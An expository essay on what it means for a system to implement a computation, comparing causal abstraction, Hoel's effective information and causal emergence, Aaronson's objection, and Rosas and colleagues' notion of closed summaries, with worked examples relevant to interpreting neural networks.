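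The right level of detail for describing a network depends on the effect we want to explain, so there may be no single best level. The sums 7 + 5 and 9 + 9 both produce a carry, but their final digits are 2 and 8, so the carry is too coarse to explain the final digit. Similarly, a summary that explains a language model's top answer may not explain the probabilities it gives to other tokens.

### What it takes to carry out a computation

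Philosophers have long asked what makes it true that a physical system, such as a brain, carries out a particular computation. An early answer was that we must be able to match the system's states to the program's states so that they occur in the right order. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this is far too easy to satisfy. Suppose a rock warms in the sun from 10.1 to 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4 degrees. If we label these temperatures "read 27 and 35", "write 2", "carry 1" and "answer 62", the rock passes through every step of the addition in the right order. By this standard, it would also run any other four-step program if we chose different labels.

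The labels only describe what happened once. A system that adds must respond correctly to changes. If we set the carry to 0, the answer must be 52, and if we change a digit, the answer must change too. Warming or cooling the rock to a temperature labelled "carry 0" would not make it then reach one labelled "answer 52". In the 1990s David Chalmers proposed a stricter requirement, that a program's state be divided into several components, each corresponding to its own part of the system, and that the parts affect one another as the components do.

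Geiger, Harding and Icard make this idea precise in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They propose that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after an invertible change of variables. They call this principle "No Computation without Abstraction".

On one account, part of a system must meet three conditions to represent something: it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the part can get it wrong. An intervention can test the last two. If we set a network's carry pattern to 1 during the sum 21 + 34, which has no carry, the pattern is wrong, and an answer of 65 instead of 55 shows that the network uses it.

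The worry about rocks applies again if we allow every invertible change of variables, because Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm then fits almost any network that gives the right answers. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that solves the task with two pairs of shapes. One variable, $D_1$, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses it. Another, $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from all four shapes, and the output copies $D_2$.

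We can define a new variable that is 1 if $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. On every input, it correctly indicates whether the second pair matches. Described using $D_1$ and this new variable, the circuit appears to compare each pair and then compare the results. To set "the first pair matches" to false in this description, we have to set $D_1$ to 0 and also replace the rule for $D_2$, which is the part of the circuit that does the computing, with one that tests whether the second pair differs.

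Geiger and colleagues are inclined to count even this as an implementation, because we can use the mapping to control the circuit in terms of the algorithm. They recognise that many people will disagree, and suggest the disagreement is about prediction. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she compares each pair separately, her method will also work with arrows as long as she can judge whether two of them match. If she had instead learned the answer for each combination of four pictures, we would have no reason to expect her to succeed with arrows.

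On this view, a good mapping uses variables that still work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that locating variables with linear maps helps predict how language models respond to variants of a task, and see this as a reason to favour linear maps. They expect the right restrictions on mappings to differ between brains and artificial networks.

This is a sensible limit on mappings, but it makes the answer depend partly on which new inputs we care about. The rock is an easier case, because its labels fail for any input other than 27 and 35.

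### Effective information

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued in 2013 that a coarse description can have stronger causal relationships than the detailed one, which they called causal emergence. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, defines their measure, effective information, for a system that moves between $n$ states. We set the system to each state equally often and see what it does next:

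$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(P(\text{next} \mid do(s_i)) \,\big\|\, \bar{P}(\text{next})\big)$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the average distribution of next states over all these interventions, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much one distribution differs from another. Effective information is high if each state has a predictable effect that differs from the other states' effects.

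In one of Hoel's examples, three of the four states lead to one another or back to themselves at random, each with probability 1/3, and the fourth always stays put. The average distribution gives each state probability 1/4. Each of the first three states contributes $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.415$ bits and the fourth contributes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so

$$EI = \frac{3 \times 0.415 + 2}{4} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

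If we merge the three random states into one, both remaining states always stay put, and the effective information is 1 bit.

The gain is possible because effective information equals $\log_2 n$ multiplied by the effectiveness, a score between 0 and 1 that falls if transitions are random or if different states have the same effect. Merging lowers $\log_2 n$ from 2 to 1 but raises the effectiveness from 0.41 to 1. Hoel compares this to sending messages over a noisy line. With the detailed description, 1.19 of the 2 bits sent per step are lost, while with the merged one, 1 bit is sent without error.

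Causal emergence can occur without randomness. Hoel describes six noiseless logic gates whose effective information rises from 2.43 to 3 bits after merging, because many of the detailed states have the same effect. The theory could therefore apply to a deterministic neural network.

### The objection about intervention distributions

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, a blog post from 2017, objects that the two figures come from different experiments. The detailed calculation sets each of the four states a quarter of the time. The merged calculation sets each of its two states half the time, which gives the detailed states weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. If we use the same weights for both descriptions, the difference disappears:

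| Weights of the four states | Detailed | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The detailed description can never do worse when both descriptions use the same weights, because anyone who knows the exact state also knows the merged state. Aaronson calls the original result "a normalization issue". He adds that reductionists already accept higher-level causes. For example, they can accept that he scratched his nose because it itched and also that his nose is made of particles that obey the laws of physics.

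Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence*, on The Intrinsic Perspective, that each description should keep its own distribution. To test a light switch, we put it in the up position half the time and the down position half the time. With weights from the detailed level, we would have to count the atomic arrangements that make up each position, and the measured strength of the switch would depend on that count. He argues that using the merged weights for the detailed states treats the detailed level as if it were the coarse one.

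Hoel is right about how people test switches, but this only justifies calculating the two numbers separately, and the objection is about what follows from comparing them. The figure of 1 bit is also the channel capacity of the detailed system, which is the most information its transitions can carry under any choice of weights. Merging the states is a way to find good weights, and it adds nothing the detailed system couldn't already do. Hoel accepts that the detailed level fixes everything about the higher one, and that nobody has proved effective information to be the only correct measure.

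Maximising effective information can also produce a misleading description. *Causal Emergence* (2022) shows that it can merge states with significantly different effects, and that merging states and then skipping a time step can give a different result from doing these in the opposite order. A small system has both problems:

| Current state | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
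| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The effective information is 0.74 bits for the detailed description and 0.76 bits, the maximum, if we merge states 1 and 2. But state 1 never leads directly to state 3, while state 2 does one time in five, so "set the system to the merged state" is as ambiguous as "raise total cholesterol". If we choose between states 1 and 2 at random, the merged description gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 that the system is still in one of them after two steps, but the true probability is 0.84. A description can therefore have the highest effective information without being a causal abstraction.

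### The revised theory

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) removes the number of states from the measure and keeps only the effectiveness. It also discards merged descriptions whose predictions are inconsistent with the detailed system. The new theory merges states step by step and adds up the gains, whereas the original chose one best level. In one system of eight states, the score rises from 0.66 to 1 as four states with identical effects merge, and merging more states does not raise it further.

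In the four-state system, the score rises from 0.41 for the detailed description to 1 for the merged one. It still rises, from 0.5 to 1, if both descriptions use the merged weights, so the revised theory no longer depends on using different distributions, which is a real improvement. Under these weights, both descriptions carry 1 bit, which the score divides by 2 for the detailed description and by 1 for the merged one. The detailed description scores lower because it distinguishes between three states that all have the same effect.

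The revised score therefore measures something close to proportionality. Hoel gives the example of a thermostat that shows 20 degrees. The room's temperature was both sufficient and necessary for that reading, while the exact positions and speeds of the particles were sufficient but not necessary, because many other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

Hoel goes further and says that the higher levels contribute causal power of their own, and that these gains can't be reduced to the detailed level even if the levels themselves can. On The Intrinsic Perspective, he writes that causal emergence is neither strong emergence (new causal powers) nor weak emergence (patterns that are merely hard to predict). But we can calculate both scores from the detailed transition probabilities, and no experiment on the system would come out differently if we rejected his interpretation. The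 scores are evidence that the merged states are better chosen as causes, but not that the whole can do anything beyond what its parts do.

### Summaries that predict their own future

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) separates two questions about a merged description, how strong its causal relationships are and whether it faithfully reproduces how the system changes. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues study the second question in *Software in the natural world* (2024). (This is Bernhard Geiger, not the Atticus Geiger who works on causal abstraction.) They start from how software works. When a computer runs the command `c = a + b`, the value of `c` depends on the values of `a` and `b`, not on the details of the transistors that store them.

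Let $X$ be the detailed state of a system over time and let $Z$ be a summary of it. The summary is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the detailed past does:

$$I(Z_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}}) = I(X_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. We can rewrite this condition as a conditional independence. Because $Z_{\text{past}}$ is a function of $X_{\text{past}}$, the chain rule for mutual information gives

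$$I(X_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}}) = I(Z_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}}) + I(X_{\text{past}}; Z_{\text{future}} \mid Z_{\text{past}})$$

The summary is closed exactly when the last term is zero, which means that

$$P(Z_{\text{future}} \mid X_{\text{past}}) = P(Z_{\text{future}} \mid Z_{\text{past}})$$

In other words, once we know the summary's past, the details don't help us predict the summary's future. The merged description of the four-state system is closed, because knowing which of the three random states the system is in doesn't help us predict whether it will stay among them. The merged description of the three-state system isn't closed, because state 2 can lead to state 3 and state 1 can't. In the addition example, the carry and the two tens digits together are enough to predict the number of tens, but the carry alone isn't.

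Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure. They group detailed histories that give the same predictions about the summary's future, then group the summary's own histories the same way. The summary is causally closed if the two groupings match, which means the summary captures every detailed difference that matters to its future. They prove that causal and informational closure are equivalent.

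A closed summary can still be uninteresting. If part of a system is pure noise, a summary that records only the noise is closed, because neither its own past nor anything else helps to predict it. To address this, Rosas and colleagues classify summaries by the computation needed to predict them, which puts the noise in the same class as a summary that never changes. Hoel makes the related criticism that closure identifies valid compressions of a system without measuring what they contribute to its causal workings.

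A further limitation of closure for a neural network is that a closed summary can predict its own next value without causing it. Suppose a system has two units, $p$ and $q$, that start with the same value, and that at each step both units copy $q$. Let the summary be the value of $p$. It is closed because $p$ always equals $q$, so its current value perfectly predicts its next one. But if we set $p$ to 0 while $q$ is 1, $p$ returns to 1 at the next step, because its next value depends only on $q$.

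Rosas and colleagues note that their causal closure supports claims about what would happen under other conditions only if the system is fully observed or its conditional probabilities stay the same under interventions. Here we observe both units, but they never differ in an ordinary run, so observation can't reveal which one matters, as with the chain and fork of perfect copies. Causal abstraction also requires the summary to predict the results of interventions, and setting $p$ alone reveals the mistake.
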